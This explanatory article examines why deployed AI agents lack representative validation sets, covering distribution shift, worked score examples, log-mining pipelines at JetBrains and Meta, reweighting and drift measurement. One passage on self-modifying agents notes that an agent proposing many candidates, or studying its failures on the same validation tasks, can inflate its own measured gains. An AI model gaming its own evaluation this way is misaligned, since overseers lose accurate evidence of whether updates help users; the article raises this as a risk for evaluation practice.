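# Why a representative validation set of future tasks is hard to collect for deployed AI agents

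## What a validation set has to represent

An AI agent is a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to continue and answer text) together with software that lets it carry out tasks, such as looking up an order, editing a file or filling in a form. An agent is deployed once real users rely on it for such tasks. Its developers keep changing it after that, and before they adopt a change, they usually check whether the new version is better by running both versions on a collection of test tasks, called the validation set. They want to know how the new version will do on tasks users haven't sent yet, but they can only test it on past tasks or invented ones.

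Most deployed agents do ordinary office work. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) reports on interviews with 20 teams that had agents in production or pilot use and a survey of practitioners behind 86 such systems. One agent prepares clinicians' requests for insurance approval, and another helps software engineers sort through incidents. Of the surveyed agents, 93% serve people rather than other software, and 68% take at most ten steps before a person intervenes. About a quarter have tens of thousands to more than a million users a day. These percentages are rough because a disproportionate share of respondents probably came from the researchers' own professional networks.

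The harness is the software around the model. In *Are Self-Evolving Agents Continual Learners?*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) include in it the system prompt (the standing instructions that precede every request), the agent's accumulated memory, its library of skills, and the control code that connects them. Testing an agent therefore always tests the model and harness together, as Anthropic's developer guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* states explicitly.

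A harness consists of text and code, which language models can write, so an agent can rewrite its own harness. A lasting change of this kind is called a self-modification. (The term also covers lasting changes to the model, but retraining after every session would be prohibitively expensive.) Chen and colleagues tested two systems that modify the harness and leave the model unchanged. GEPA rewrites a strategy section in the system prompt after reviewing earlier attempts. Meta-Harness uses a coding agent to edit the prompt, the memory and skill files, and the control code, and it keeps an edit only if accuracy on validation tasks goes up. In Meta-Harness, the validation set therefore determines whether users get the current agent or the candidate that would replace it.

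Of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed, 15 had no curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied instead on user feedback, production monitoring and A/B tests, which give different users different versions and compare the results. Four of the other five assembled a set from material they already had, such as support tickets and logs, and one built its set from scratch with expert labels. The interviews also show why so few teams try. Regulated fields lack public data, so experts have to write the tasks, which took some teams months. No single set fits every client when each has its own tools. The right outcome is also often slow to appear. For example, an insurance agent's mistakes surface as financial losses or delayed approvals. *Federation over Harness* (Yao, Rabbani and Li, 2026) calls the design of a representative validation set a "fundamental challenge" and leaves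 methods that need one out of its comparison, because a set biased towards some tasks or environments would make the results unreliable.

### The score that matters

"Representative" has an exact meaning here. A task, in Anthropic's usage, is a single test with defined inputs and criteria for success. Language models vary from run to run, so an agent does not simply pass or fail a task; it has a success rate on it, perhaps 90% on one and 50% on another. Users, for their part, send some kinds of task far more often than others. The kinds of task that an agent receives, with the share of each, make up its task distribution, and the one it meets in use during the period that matters is the deployment distribution. The agent's expected score is the average of its success rates, weighted by those shares:

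score(A) = Σ p(t) × v(A, t)

where p(t) is the share of task t in the deployment distribution and v(A, t) is the success rate of agent A on that task. A candidate deserves adoption if its score is higher than the current agent's under the same p.

Developers can't run an agent on every possible task, so they test it on a sample. Suppose they pick tasks at random from last quarter's requests, in which task t had the share q(t). The average success rate on the sample will be close to Σ q(t) × v(A, t), and closer the more tasks they pick. This is the score they want if q and p are the same distribution. If the two differ, a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the agent's success rate on last quarter's tasks. Random selection prevents developers from favouring certain requests, but it doesn't make last quarter's requests representative of future tasks. Developers who know both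 q and p can reweight the results, but only for kinds of task that are in the sample. Anthropic lists "false confidence" among the drawbacks of automated tests that do not match real usage.

### How tasks move away from the set

A distribution shift is a difference between the distribution a system is tested on and the one it encounters in use. Machine-learning researchers have long studied it as dataset shift, which *Shift Happens* (2021) defines as any change in the joint probability of inputs and their correct labels. *Challenges in Benchmarking Stream Learning Algorithms with Real-world Data* (2020) formally sets out the three standard types. In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between input and label stays the same. In prior probability shift, the proportions of the classes change but each class looks the same as before. In concept shift, the relation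 between input and label changes. These types were defined for classifiers, which sort inputs into classes and don't use tools. A slightly different division is more practical for agents, and an online shop's support agent can illustrate all of it.

Sometimes only the mix of tasks changes. In December the shop's customers mostly ask where their parcels are, and in January they mostly want to send things back, but the right answer to each request stays the same. *Scoped Verification for Reliable Long-Horizon Agentic Context Evolution under Distribution Shift* (2026) reproduces this kind of change in a controlled experiment. The agent learns from ten batches of 42 tasks that alternate between two mixtures of user intents. Its progress is measured throughout on the same 66 held-out tasks, which play no part in its learning.

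In other cases the right answer to the same request changes. The shop cuts its refund period from 60 days to 30, and a customer who writes on day 45 should now get a polite refusal. An answer key from before the cut would mark that refusal as a failure and favour a candidate that still pays out. *Managing dataset shift by adversarial validation for credit scoring* (2021) describes a similar case in lending, where a new loan policy or interest rate can alter the risk that the same customer poses. One task stream in Chen and colleagues' experiment comes close to this kind of shift, although the requests themselves also change. The tools stay the same, but requests in the first half lack details that the agent must ask for, while requests in the second half are complete, so a habit of asking that was correct earlier now counts against the agent.

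The tools or the environment can also change. If the shop moves to a new order system, the agent may fail at a parcel query it used to handle well because the old lookup command no longer exists. New tools can also make new requests possible. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) models this growth by expanding the agent's tools and skills from stage to stage, although any one task needs only a small part of them.

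These changes affect different parts of the formula. A new mix of tasks changes the shares p(t) but not the success rates, so old test results can be reused with new weights. A new right answer or a new tool changes v(A, t), so the old tasks have to be regraded or rerun in the new environment. In practice the changes arrive together, and they hurt performance. *Adaptive Auto-Harness* (2026) replayed two streams of tasks with a frozen harness and with one that kept updating. The frozen harness fell further behind as the incoming tasks became less like the earlier ones. The correlation was −0.53, which is substantial but leaves most of the variation unexplained.

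### A worked example

A change in the mix of requests is the simplest of these cases, and it is enough to reverse a decision. Suppose the support agent gets four types of request. A new line in the candidate's prompt tells it to act at once instead of asking follow-up questions. This helps with order status and does harm where the facts are in dispute. All the numbers in this example are invented.

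| Task type | Past share | Future share | Candidate minus current agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order status | 50% | 35% | +5 points |
| Address changes | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| Returns | 15% | 15% | 0 |
| Disputed charges | 5% | 20% | −15 points |

The candidate raises the score by 0.50 × 5 − 0.05 × 15 = 1.75 points on the past mix, but lowers it by 1.25 points on the future mix (0.35 × 5 − 0.20 × 15 = −1.25). Developers who test on past requests will adopt it and make their agent worse. This is a false acceptance, meaning the adoption of a candidate that is no better than the current agent on the task distribution that matters. The measurements are correct, but disputed charges, where the candidate is weak, make up only 5% of the past mix and 20% of the future mix.

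In real experiments, it is fairly common to see gains on one type of request and losses on another. In the stream with the missing details, Meta-Harness finished 11.5 points above its starting harness on requests that call for a question and 2.0 points below it on those that do not. That is a clear overall gain if the two types are equally common, but a net loss if fewer than about 15% of requests call for a question. Each figure rests on 50 held-out tasks, so the two-point loss may well be noise, but a real loss of that size would have the same effect.

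To work out how far a shift can move a result, we need a measure of the distance between two distributions. Total variation distance is the share of probability that must move to turn one into the other. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with nothing in common. For a list of types, it is half the sum of the absolute differences in share. Here that is ½ × (0.15 + 0 + 0 + 0.15) = 0.15, which means that fifteen in every hundred requests have moved from order status to disputed charges.

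The bound follows from asking what each moved request can do to the average. When a request moves from one type to another, the candidate's gain on the first type drops out and its gain on the second comes in. The effect can be no larger than the distance between the best and the worst type, which here runs from +5 to −15, a range of 20 points. So

change in the measured difference ≤ total variation distance × range of the per-type differences

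and in the example 0.15 × 20 = 3 points. The actual change, from +1.75 to −1.25, is exactly 3, because all of the movement went from the candidate's best type to its worst. Had the same fifteen requests moved from address changes to returns, the distance would again be 0.15 and the result would not have changed at all. The bound describes the worst case, and the worst case can happen.

The inequality also gives a safety margin. If the measured gain is 1.75 points and the range is 20, the gain stays positive under any change of mix with a distance below 1.75 / 20 = 0.0875. Developers who don't have results for each type have to allow for a range of 200 points, because the gain on a type could be anywhere from −100 (the current agent solves every task and the candidate solves none) to +100 (the reverse). A distance of 0.15 could then move the result by 30 points, and a bound that loose isn't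 useful. Recording results by type can narrow the range and tighten the bound.

The bound also assumes that the per-type differences stay fixed. It doesn't cover a new refund policy or a new order system, and it can fail if the tasks within a type become harder. If a type was absent from the past tasks, its difference hasn't been measured, so the range has to include a guess. Within those limits the inequality is general, and *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of it for a single agent's score.

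### Too few tasks, the wrong tasks, tasks used too often

If a validation set has too few tasks, the measured gain can differ from the one users will get. Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks taken from real failures, since early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Detecting smaller effects, such as the 1.75-point gain in the example, takes more tasks. If the two versions get different results on one task in five, the standard error (the typical size of the chance error) is about 6 points with 50 tasks. It takes roughly 2,600 tasks before a gain of 1.75 points equals two standard errors. The problem is worst for rare types of task. A random set of 50 tasks from the past mix contains two or three disputed charges on average, and about one such set in thirteen contains none.

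Having the wrong tasks is a separate error that a larger validation set does not fix. As the number of tasks from the past mix grows from 2,600 to a hundred times that, the measured gain converges on +1.75, but the change on future tasks is −1.25. A narrow margin of error is a little dangerous here because it encourages confidence in the wrong number.

Overuse can also spoil a validation set, even a large one drawn from exactly the right distribution. Suppose developers run 20 candidates on the same 50 tasks, and every candidate is exactly as good as the current agent. If their chance errors are independent, the best candidate will appear to be about 12 points better, and developers who adopt it will have selected for luck. An agent that modifies itself can propose candidates far faster than a human team can. It may also have studied its failures on the same tasks, in which case its score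 partly reflects how well it has learned those tasks.

These errors arise at different steps. A shortage of tasks arises during collection, because every task needs a clear statement, a working environment and a way to grade the result. The wrong tasks also enter during collection, through the choice of which past requests to keep, and the mismatch grows as demand, policies and tools change. Adopting an update can widen it further if users respond to the changed agent by asking for different things. Overuse arises at the decision step and builds up each time developers, or the agent itself, use the scores to choose what to try next.

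## Collecting tasks from production records

Users' past requests are the most direct evidence of what they will ask an agent to do. Production records are stored logs of those requests and of what the deployed agent did with them. They contain wording, gaps and odd combinations of demands that nobody would think to invent. To turn these records into a validation set, developers decide whose requests the set should represent, choose what counts as one task and how much weight each task gets, draw a sample, discard what they can't test, rebuild the conditions in which the agent worked, and attach a score. Each step loses requests, usually more of some types than others.

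### Whose requests, and when

A set of tasks can only be representative of a specific target. *Coding-Agent Benchmarks Should Match Their Users' Task Flows* (Slinko, Golubev and Titov, 2026) defines the target of a set of programming tasks by a population of users, the product they use, a rule for which sessions count, and the dates of the measurement. The dates matter because the mix of requests shifts as products and models change. The paper's own target is the everyday work of developers who use the coding agent inside JetBrains' programming software.

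The three researchers, who work at JetBrains, collected 4,782 sessions with about 14,000 user messages. A session is one conversation between a developer and the agent. A language model sorted every message into one of 16 types, such as fixing a bug, adding a feature, explaining existing code, planning a change or running a command. From these labels the researchers computed three distributions, which together they call a Task Flow: how many messages a session has, how often each type of message occurs, and how often one type follows another. The order matters because two products can receive the same shares of bug fixes and questions but still involve different work. For example, a question asked after a fix may be about code the agent has just changed, rather than code the developer wrote.

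The researchers compared these sessions with SWE-Bench Pro, a public set of programming tasks that gives the agent one detailed description and grades the final code. New features make up 54.7% of its tasks and bug fixes 39.1%, for a total of 93.8%. In the JetBrains messages, the same two types make up 18.9% and 25.9%, or about 45% together. All other types of request therefore account for more than half of the messages but only about 6% of SWE-Bench Pro. The labels are approximate. When three language models labelled the same 100 sessions, pairs of models agreed on 76% of labels on average, and the researchers had no human-labelled sample to check them against. Errors of that size could move the shares by several percentage points, but would be unlikely to close a 49-point gap.

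A team without its own production records might use a public collection instead. Slinko and colleagues ran the same classifier on three public collections of coding sessions, and each had a different mix of tasks from JetBrains and from the other two. SpecStory came closest to JetBrains but had more planning, DataClaw consisted mostly of commands to execute and short operational messages, and execution and planning dominated SWE-chat. The comparison is qualitative, and the collections differ in users, products and collection method, so it can't show which of these causes the differences in mix. The researchers conclude that no single mix is realistic for everyone, but they accept the closest public collection as a provisional target if developers disclose the substitution.

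The mismatch is larger across the whole economy. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) used a language model to assign 10,288 tasks, sampled from 43 public sets containing 72,342 tasks, to US occupations. Computing and mathematical work dominates the sets, although it accounts for only 7.6% of US employment. Management accounts for 1.4% of the examples and legal work for 0.3%, even though most of the work in both fields is digital. The researchers attribute the imbalance to convenience, since tasks are easier to build in fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to check. A set for one agent shouldn't mirror national employment, because a shop's support agent needn't draft contracts, but companies show the same preference for checkable work when they build sets from their own records.

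### What counts as one task, and how much it counts

Developers can divide a log into messages, sessions or finished jobs, and the choice changes the mix of tasks they collect. Of the JetBrains sessions, 50.9% contain a single user message and 33% contain at least three, so about half of a random sample of sessions would be one-off requests. But the single-message sessions supply only about 17% of the 14,000 messages, while those with at least three supply roughly 70%. A random sample of messages would therefore consist mostly of requests from the middle of a conversation, which are shorter (16 to 19 words on average, against 31 for opening messages) and often make no sense without the earlier messages. A finished job, such as a completed code change or a settled complaint, is closest to what users care about, but one job can stretch over several sessions, and many sessions never produce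 one.

Slinko and colleagues also tested whether the form of the conversation affects the results. They split each of 700 SWE-Bench Pro tasks into three successive messages and kept the requirements and the final tests the same. Across four models, the split roughly doubled the cost of a run. Success rates went up for some models and down for others, by amounts largely comparable to the variation between repeated runs. The researchers then added questions about the code, which agents had to answer along the way, to bring the tasks closer to what JetBrains users do. They measured the closeness with an alignment score:

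alignment = 100 × (S_length × S_type × S_order)^(1/3)

where each S is 1 if the set and the target have the same distribution of session lengths, message types or transitions, and 0 if the two have nothing in common. Because the score multiplies the three parts, a complete mismatch in one of them brings it down to zero. The original single-message tasks score zero against a target that includes only sessions with three or more messages. Splitting raised the score to 59.6, and the added questions raised it to 77.8. With the questions added, success rates again gave no stable ranking of the models. The clear effect is on cost, which developers would badly underestimate if they tested only single messages. Whether the form of the conversation changes which agent wins remains open, because the experiment was a pilot with three runs per condition and no significance tests. It also left out planning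 and code review, which are hard to check automatically.

The score also depends on how developers weight the tasks. The expected score weights each task by its frequency, but developers can also weight by value or harm. *AlphaEval* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) contains 94 tasks built with seven companies in six fields of work. It averages the six fields equally, so 11 recruitment tasks together count as much as 23 procurement tasks. It also estimates the cost of having professionals do the work, which would take them about 2,420 hours for the whole set. A company can use such estimates to give more weight to expensive tasks.

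To weight by harm, developers multiply each share p(t) by the cost c(t) of a mistake and rescale:

w(t) = p(t) × c(t) / Σ p(s) × c(s)

where the sum runs over all types s. In the invented example of the support agent, disputed charges made up 5% of past requests, and the candidate was 15 points worse on them. Suppose a mistake on a disputed charge costs ten times as much as any other. The weight of disputed charges then rises from 5% to 34%, and the candidate's gain of 1.75 points on the past mix becomes a loss of 3.4 points. The requests are the same as before, and only the developers' view of what matters has changed.

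If developers choose tasks to match how often they appear in production records, the set will contain almost no rare requests. Slinko and colleagues therefore recommend separate test sets for rare but consequential requests, such as deletion commands or reviews of security-relevant code, and reporting those results separately from the main score.

### Which records developers can use

Once they have a target, developers should draw records at random from everything that fits it, and draw whole sessions, because messages within a session depend on one another. Many teams start from failures instead, as Anthropic's guide advises. This helps them find things to fix, but results on a set of failures don't estimate the agent's overall score. They can also make a new version look better than it is. Suppose an agent solves some kind of request 80% of the time and fails the rest by chance. If developers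 collect those failures and test a candidate on them, the candidate will seem to have fixed most of them, even if it is identical to the current agent. Running both versions afresh on the same tasks removes this false gain, but the set still over-represents requests that the current agent is more likely to fail.

Developers can sample only records that the company has stored and that they have permission to read. In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 69% of agents retrieved confidential data. Some teams in the interviews, including one that handles medical records, have contracts that forbid the model provider from training on user data. These contracts don't cover whether the developers themselves may keep a patient's request as a test task and run it through every new version for years. The patient's consent would have to cover that use.

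One answer is to collect less data, as Slinko and colleagues did. They used only the users' messages, without the agent's replies, the code or the tool logs, and analysed them only in aggregate. The resulting distributions reveal nothing about individual sessions, so a company could keep them after deleting the messages. The messages are enough to measure the shares p(t), but running an agent on a task also requires the files, accounts and tool outputs that the researchers chose to leave out.

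Another option is to keep the tasks inside the company, as Meta does with a set that contains its proprietary code. Outsiders then can't inspect the tasks or repeat the results. Lu and colleagues instead looked for partner companies willing to share anonymised data. Even these companies were cautious about revealing how they judge quality, because their criteria contain competitively valuable knowledge.

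The need for permission also affects which tasks are collected, because the public collections come from people who chose to publish their sessions, and people with sensitive work are presumably less likely to do so. The users behind WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations, are an unusual group too. Deletion rules make the set over-represent requests whose outcomes arrive quickly. If a company deletes its records after 30 days and an insurer needs 60 days to rule on an appeal, the request is gone before anyone knows whether the agent handled it well.

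### From tens of thousands of changes to 132 tasks

*REAP* (Jha, Paltenghi and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated pipeline, also called REAP, that turns the records of Meta's coding assistant into a validation set called Harvest. Each Harvest task pairs a developer's original message with tests that fail before the correct code change and pass after it. The agent being tested receives only the message.

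The pipeline starts from code changes that the assistant helped to write and that Meta approved and merged into its codebase. Each merged change provides an example of an acceptable answer. But this first condition excludes every request that the developer abandoned or on which the assistant failed so badly that none of its code was kept. A better candidate could improve the most on these requests.

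REAP then drops any change that took more than one conversation, so that each remaining change comes from exactly one request. For Harvest, the team also kept only conversations with a single user message. If Meta's developers send follow-up messages as often as JetBrains' developers do, that rule alone excludes about half of all sessions. Jha and colleagues chose the rule for this study and say the pipeline could be extended to longer conversations.

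The next filters apply to the message itself. REAP removes messages that mention the finished change by its number, because an agent could look up the solution with Meta's internal tools. It also removes automatic template messages, such as requests to summarise a conversation. A language model then reads the start of each remaining message and assigns the message one of 17 types. REAP keeps bug fixes, new features and refactoring (improving the structure of code without changing what it does) because tests can check them. It removes requests for documentation, explanations and purely visual changes.

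Two of the researchers checked 100 of these decisions, half of them acceptances and half rejections, and after discussion agreed with the classifier on 87. They had agreed with each other on only 85 before the discussion, so the classifier did about as well as a person. Three of the 50 accepted messages were untestable, while ten of the 50 rejected ones were testable. Jha and colleagues consider wrong rejections the safer kind of error, because they make the set smaller but don't make its scores less reliable. But these errors also bias the set against implicit requests for a code change, such as "Can you add some logs". Five of the ten were requests of this kind, which the classifier took for requests to investigate.

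Each remaining change must have suitable tests, and Meta must still be able to remove it from its current code. The build system proposes tests that the change is likely to affect, that currently pass, and that aren't known to be unreliable. A second language model reads the source of each test and discards those with no real connection to the change. REAP then runs the remaining tests three times on the code without the change. It keeps only tests that fail on the third run, since start-up faults in the test machinery can affect the first two. It discards any change with no tests left.

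Jha and colleagues collected 132 tasks from tens of thousands of changes, a yield of about one in a hundred at best. They do not give exact counts for the stages in between. *Trace2Eval* (2026) has a much higher yield, with 129 tasks from 300 candidates drawn from real coding sessions, but an algorithm had already selected those 300.

The order of the filters also affects which tasks are kept. An earlier version of REAP ran the tests before checking their relevance and produced 108 tasks. The new version, which checks relevance first, kept 95 of these and added 37 others. It kept all the fixes to types, builds and code style, about 84% of the feature requests, and only 60% of the tasks that remove unused code. That last rate makes sense, because deleting unused code rarely makes a failing test pass.

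### Why an old environment is hard to rebuild

The simplest approach would be to test an agent on the code exactly as it was on the day of the request. This is often possible for a small open-source project. It is harder at Meta, which keeps its code in one very large repository, because restoring an old version of the code doesn't restore the systems around it. Code search and navigation services index the latest version and can't be rolled back. Command-line tools and compilers expire after 30 to 365 days. The build system depends on indexes that expire within days or weeks, and regenerating them for old code may fail. Logs of past test failures disappear quickly, and company policy may forbid running outdated code near live systems.

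REAP therefore starts from the current code and reverts only the change in question. The resulting codebase never existed, because it lacks that change but includes everything colleagues have added since. It also lacks any local changes the developer had not yet committed at the time. Jha and colleagues hope to restore these from recorded snapshots in future. If later work conflicts with the old change, REAP can't revert it cleanly and the task is lost. Frequently edited parts of the codebase probably lose their tasks first. A fixed set of tasks would shrink month by month, so Meta replaces its tasks on a rolling basis.

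Agents that don't write code face a version of the same problem. When a customer asks a support agent about a parcel, the log contains only the order data that the agent looked up. A candidate agent that checks the payment history first will find nothing there, unless the company saved a copy of the whole database from that moment. Developers can have a language model make up plausible responses from the missing systems, as *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) does. But it is difficult to tell whether such a simulation is faithful without comparing it to the original, and the originals needed to reproduce the recorded runs were not available for two of the nine environments in that work, Android and software engineering.

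### Attaching a score

Tests determine the score on code tasks. Jha and colleagues ran five models on the 132 tasks, three times each, and the models solved between 42.9% and 58.2% of them. The top three were within about one percentage point, which is less than the variation between runs. The set can therefore separate strong models from weaker ones, but it can't rank the top three.

The team also used Harvest to make decisions about the harness. Giving the agent files with notes on Meta's codebase raised the success rate of a basic harness by 6.4 points, but left that of a more advanced one unchanged or slightly lower. If two versions get different results on one task in five, the standard error of their difference on 132 tasks is about 4 points, so the 6.4-point gain is encouraging but not conclusive. The score is also a limited measure of success, because the median task has a single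 test that goes from failing to passing, and an agent can pass one test without doing everything the developer wanted.

Most deployed agents have no tests to run. Pan and colleagues asked how practitioners evaluate their agents, and 74% named human judgement, 52% a language model as judge and 42% fixed rules, with several answers allowed. Only 31 people answered, so the 74% would have a margin of error of about 15 points even if they were a random sample, which they were not. According to the interviews, human judgement remains central because customer support, personnel work and compliance call for expertise that a simple rule can't capture. Several teams build their test sets gradually, starting with a few questions and approved answers, then collecting user interactions and having experts review each addition. This expert work is partly why a set can take months to build.

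Lu and colleagues spent about a month with each company to define tasks and scores, meeting at least once a week. One partner in clinical research first described its need as converting Word documents into a structured data format. Through the meetings, the researchers learned that this required a chain of four reasoning steps, from identifying the phases of a trial to checking constraints between form fields. Often no answer key existed, so the researchers had to reconstruct one from real business decisions. In a recruitment task, the agent picks six of 24 applicants, and its score depends on how well its picks match the people the company chose to interview. This makes the task authentic, but because the company's past judgement defines the right answer, an agent loses points if it picks a better applicant whom the recruiters overlooked.

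The best combination of model and harness scored 64.41 out of 100 on these tasks. The same model scored 53.45 in a different harness, so the set tests the whole agent. Several partners raised their standards during the project as agents improved, so an answer key can go out of date even when the requests are still current.

The same researchers surveyed 27 companies that sell AI products and asked whether they were confident, after each update, that the new version was better. Seventeen (63.0%) had low confidence, two had none, and seven had high confidence. Only three had a structured test set with automatic evaluation, and at 19, developers did the testing alongside their other work. All 27 were affiliated with one startup accelerator, and 23 other invited companies did not respond. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about AI companies in general, but they are consistent with what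 Pan and colleagues heard in their interviews.

### What the losses do to the mix

Consent, filtering, rebuilding and scoring each keep a certain share of every type of request. Multiplying these shares gives the overall keep rate for each type in the final set. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a coding agent receives 1,000 requests of four types.

| Type of request | Share of requests | Keep rate | Tasks in the set | Share of the set |
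|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bug fixes | 40% | 50% | 200 | 74% |
| New features | 30% | 20% | 60 | 22% |
| Long debugging sessions | 20% | 5% | 10 | 4% |
| Explanations | 10% | 0% | 0 | 0% |

The set has 270 tasks, all real user requests, and nearly three quarters are bug fixes. The total variation distance between the requests and the set is 0.34 before any time has passed, more than twice the 0.15 that was enough to reverse a decision in the support-agent example.

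Developers who know the original share of each task type can correct part of this by reweighting. They divide the weight of each task by the keep rate of its type, so a debugging task counts ten times as much as a bug fix. If the agent solves 60% of the bug fixes, 50% of the features and 40% of the debugging tasks, the unweighted average over the set is 57%, and the reweighted average over these three types is 52%.

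The correction raises the standard error from about 3.0 to 4.3 points, roughly what a properly proportioned sample of 130 tasks would give. Nearly two thirds of the remaining variance comes from the ten debugging tasks, on which the measured success rate could easily be off by 15 points or more. The most efficient way to reduce the error would be to find more debugging tasks, even if each took several times the effort to find, since more bug fixes would hardly help.

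Weighting cannot correct for the missing explanations, because the records contain none to weight. The three measured types contribute 0.4 × 60 + 0.3 × 50 + 0.2 × 40 = 47 points to the score, and explanations contribute between 0 and 10, so the true score is between 47% and 57%. The plain average of 57% is right only if the agent handles every explanation perfectly. The uncertainty is larger when developers compare a candidate with the current agent. The candidate could be from 100 points worse to 100 points better at explanations, which moves the overall difference by up to 10 points in either direction. Without testing any explanations, the developers could be sure of an improvement only if the other three types together contributed a gain of more than 10 points.

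Developers can reweight tasks only if they know each task type's share of requests before the first filter. The two company studies complement each other. JetBrains' method needs only users' messages to measure the mix of types, while Meta's produces tasks that an agent can run but loses most of that mix in the process. A team can label a large random sample of its requests by type and count the types again after every filter. This would show what weights to use and which types the team has no evidence about.

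Reweighting also assumes that the surviving tasks of each type resemble the lost ones. Jha and colleagues expect Harvest to lean towards cleaner and better-specified requests. *Choosing Coding-Agent Benchmarks for Practice* (Shayanfar, Gallaba and Hassan, 2026) shows how much tasks of the same type can vary. It compares 2,487 tasks from five public sets by how widely the correct change spreads through the code, how much it adds relative to what it removes, and how central the affected code is. Every pair of sets differed on at least two of these three measures, including pairs whose tasks carry the same label. Agents also tended to succeed more often on changes that were less spread out and touched less central code. If the filters keep small, self-contained bug fixes more often than others, the measured success rate on bug fixes will be too high, and reweighting by type will not reveal the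 error.

Shayanfar and colleagues advise teams to compare candidate test tasks with their own completed changes on such measures. Teams could then detect a set of bug fixes that are all smaller than their usual ones, but they would still miss requests that never led to a completed change, because neither the test tasks nor the completed changes include them.

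## Measuring how far the tasks have moved

A validation set that matched users' requests when developers collected it may no longer match them six months later. To find out, developers compare requests from two periods, such as the quarter the set came from and the past month. The comparison should measure the size of the change and put an upper limit on how much of it could be due to chance.

### Comparing two periods by category

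Developers draw a random sample of requests from each period, sort both samples into the same categories, and calculate the total variation distance (half the sum of the absolute differences in each category's share). This distance was 0.15 for the online shop's support agent, but that example assumed the exact shares were known. Shares estimated from a sample contain chance errors, which don't cancel out because the formula adds absolute differences. The distance between two samples will therefore almost always be above zero, even if users' requests haven't changed.

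Cai and colleagues prove a limit on this error. Suppose each sample has n requests, sorted into m categories that the developers fixed in advance. With probability at least 1 − β, the measured distance then differs from the true distance between the category shares by no more than

√(m/n) + √(2 ln(2/β) / n)

The term √(m/n) covers the typical error, which grows with the number of categories because each category's share has its own error. The other term allows for an unusually unrepresentative sample. With 20 categories, 1,000 requests per period and 95% confidence (β = 0.05), the limit is 0.14 + 0.09 = 0.23. With 100,000 requests per period it is 0.023, so a hundred times the data reduces the limit to a tenth. If the samples differ in size, the limit is the average of the values for the two sizes. An archive of 100,000 old requests therefore helps only to a limited extent if the latest week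 has only 1,000, since the limit is still 0.125.

For the support agent, with four types and 1,000 requests per period, the error limit is 0.15, as large as the distance. If the measured distance is 0.15, the true distance could be anywhere from almost zero to 0.30. The candidate's gain of 1.75 points was safe only for distances below 0.0875. Even if the measured distance were zero, the developers would need about 2,900 requests per period to lower the error limit to 0.0875.

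The limit is cautious because it holds for any set of shares. Developers who only want to know whether anything has changed can use a more sensitive test. They combine the two samples, split the requests at random into two groups, measure the distance between the groups, and repeat this many times. For the support agent, the groups would be about 0.03 apart on average, so a distance of 0.15 between the original samples almost certainly reflects a real change. With 20 equally common categories, the average would be about 0.08. But this test doesn't give an upper limit on the change, and the safety margin requires one.

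Both calculations assume that requests are independent, but messages from the same session are not. Cai and colleagues allow for this by lowering β. For each period, developers estimate the total variation distance between the joint distribution of their records and that of independent records, then subtract both distances from β. If the distances add up to 0.02, a β of 0.05 becomes 0.03. In practice, developers will rarely know these distances. It is simpler to draw a small sample from a large log, so that two requests seldom come from the same session.

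### Coarse and fine categories

The measured distance depends on how tasks are categorized, and merging categories can reduce it but never increase it. Suppose the shop's developers had combined order status and disputed charges into one category, "account questions". Order status fell by 15 points and disputed charges rose by 15, so the combined category would have stayed at 55% and the measured distance would have been zero, even though this shift turned the candidate's gain into a loss.

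Cai and colleagues state that if an agent has the same success rate on every task within a category, its score can change by no more than the distance between categories. If success rates within a category vary by up to ζ, the limit rises to the distance plus ζ, and ζ can easily be the larger of the two. Suppose the support agent succeeds on 95% of order-status questions about single parcels but only 60% of those about orders split into several parcels. Then ζ is at least 0.35. Split orders could become much more common in December without changing the share of order-status questions, so the measured distance would not reflect the shift.

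Good categories therefore group tasks by how well the agents do on them, which isn't always the same as grouping them by topic. Finer categories lower ζ but need more data. Going from 20 categories to 200 raises the error limit for 1,000 requests per period from 0.23 to 0.53, and developers need about 5,500 requests per period to bring it back to 0.23. Many company agents get too few requests for such a detailed weekly comparison. A reasonable compromise is a short list of categories, with extra ones for requests on which the current agent and recent candidates have differed most.

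### New users with different habits

Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) applied such categories to Microsoft's Bing Copilot, a general chatbot. They sampled about 1,000 conversations a day from April to September 2024, 175,061 in all, and a language model assigned each to one of nine user intents. Between the first ten days and the last ten, information lookup (simple factual questions) fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of tasks, and website navigation fell from 5.3% to 1.7%. Information gathering (more complex research) rose from 12.7% to 19.2%, and text generation rose from 6.1% to 11.6%.

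These figures put the total variation distance between 0.168 and 0.303. The distance equals the sum of all the falls in share, and the two known falls add up to 13.2 + 3.6 = 16.8 points, which sets the minimum. Any further falls must come from the other five intents, which together started at 13.5%, so the maximum is 16.8 + 13.5 = 30.3 points. Each ten-day period contains roughly 9,600 conversations, which gives an error limit of just under 0.06, so chance can't explain a change of this size.

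Hicke and Tomlinson tested whether the overall trend came from people learning to use the chatbot for harder things, and found that individual users had hardly changed. They took a separate sample of 11,905 users, with about 250 for each number of active days from 1 to 49 and another 250 for 50 or more, and compared the first quarter of each person's active days with the last. Users active on ten days or fewer showed no significant change in intents, and the changes among more active users were small and sometimes ran against the overall trend. Over time, people also tried 10–30% fewer different intents and subjects, so they were settling into habits.

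Most of the overall change came from new users. The best evidence comes from people who were active on only one to four days and had little time to change. Those who first appeared later in the period already behaved like the later population. Averages could still hide individuals who changed in opposite directions. The labels are also imperfect. In earlier work with similar instructions, a stronger model's intent labels agreed only moderately with human labels.

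The way the researchers selected users probably makes the shift look larger than it was across all Copilot users, including established ones with settled habits. To catch people's first conversations, the researchers excluded everyone who had used Copilot between January and March. The sample therefore contained only newcomers in early April, and heavy users built up in it over the summer. This alone would move the mix of tasks towards those that heavy users prefer, though the comparison of brief users shows that it doesn't explain the whole shift.

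If other products follow the same pattern, a team that monitors a fixed group of long-standing users will see almost no shift and may conclude that its validation set is still current. It would do better to record when each user arrived and compare newcomers' requests with everyone else's. For a company's internal agent, the newcomers might be a second department that starts using it.

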